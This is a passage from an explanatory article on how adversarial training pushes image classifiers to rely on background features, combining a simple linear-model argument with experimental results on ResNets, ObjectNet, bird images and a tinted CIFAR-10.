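Here σ is the typical size of the prediction error without an attack, and c₁ ≈ 0.80 and c₂ ≈ 0.36 are constants. The term ε · ‖θ‖ is the furthest an attacker with budget ε can shift the prediction. The size of the weights, ‖θ‖, is their straight-line length for an L2 budget and the sum of their absolute values for an L∞ budget.

Suppose three background features always agree with one core feature in the training data. One linear model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature, and another puts 0.25 on each of the four features. Both make the same predictions on the training data. An L2 attacker can change a model's output in proportion to the length of its weight vector, which is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The same attack therefore does half as much damage to the second model, so adversarial training favours it even though it relies on the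 background. If the background features later reverse while the core feature stays at 1, the first model still predicts 1, but the second predicts 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

Spreading the weights does not help against an L∞ attacker, because they add up to 1 either way. The background helps only if its features vary on a larger scale. A background feature with values three times as large needs a weight of only one third, which cuts the attacker's effect to a third.

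To see whether this happens in real networks, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with L2 budgets and half with L∞. Hardened models are less accurate to begin with, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy on unusual images by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ratio was about the same for hardened and normal models when noise, blur or similar distortions affected the whole picture, but it was lower for hardened models on ObjectNet.

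ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background, so results on it alone don't identify the cause. Two other tests changed only the background. One compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2 models, but only five of the ten L∞ models, lost more accuracy than normal models when the backgrounds were random. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget had a relative drop of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the normal version.

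The other test used pictures of land birds and water birds, most of which had a matching background during training. When the background did not match, all ten L2 models and six of the ten L∞ models lost more accuracy than normal models. The difference between L2 and L∞ training fits the theory, and it means the conflict between resisting attacks and coping with new surroundings is much clearer for L2 training.

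Adversarial training favours features that are hard to change within the budget, and these can include the background. This is why these results seem to contradict the idea that hardening removes features people don't use. A lake behind a bird is large and visible, so a small perturbation can't easily turn it into a forest. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the lake can be a robust feature even though it is not part of the bird. Some features that are hard to change are no more reliable in a new place than a faint texture.

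Moayeri and colleagues added a misleading feature to CIFAR-10 and confirmed that such a feature can protect against attacks. They tinted most images from five classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. The more consistently the tint matched the class, the more accurate the classifiers were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A classifier that relied on such a feature would score well on a standard robustness test, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. To detect the problem, an operator would also have to test the hardened model on images from the places where it will be used.
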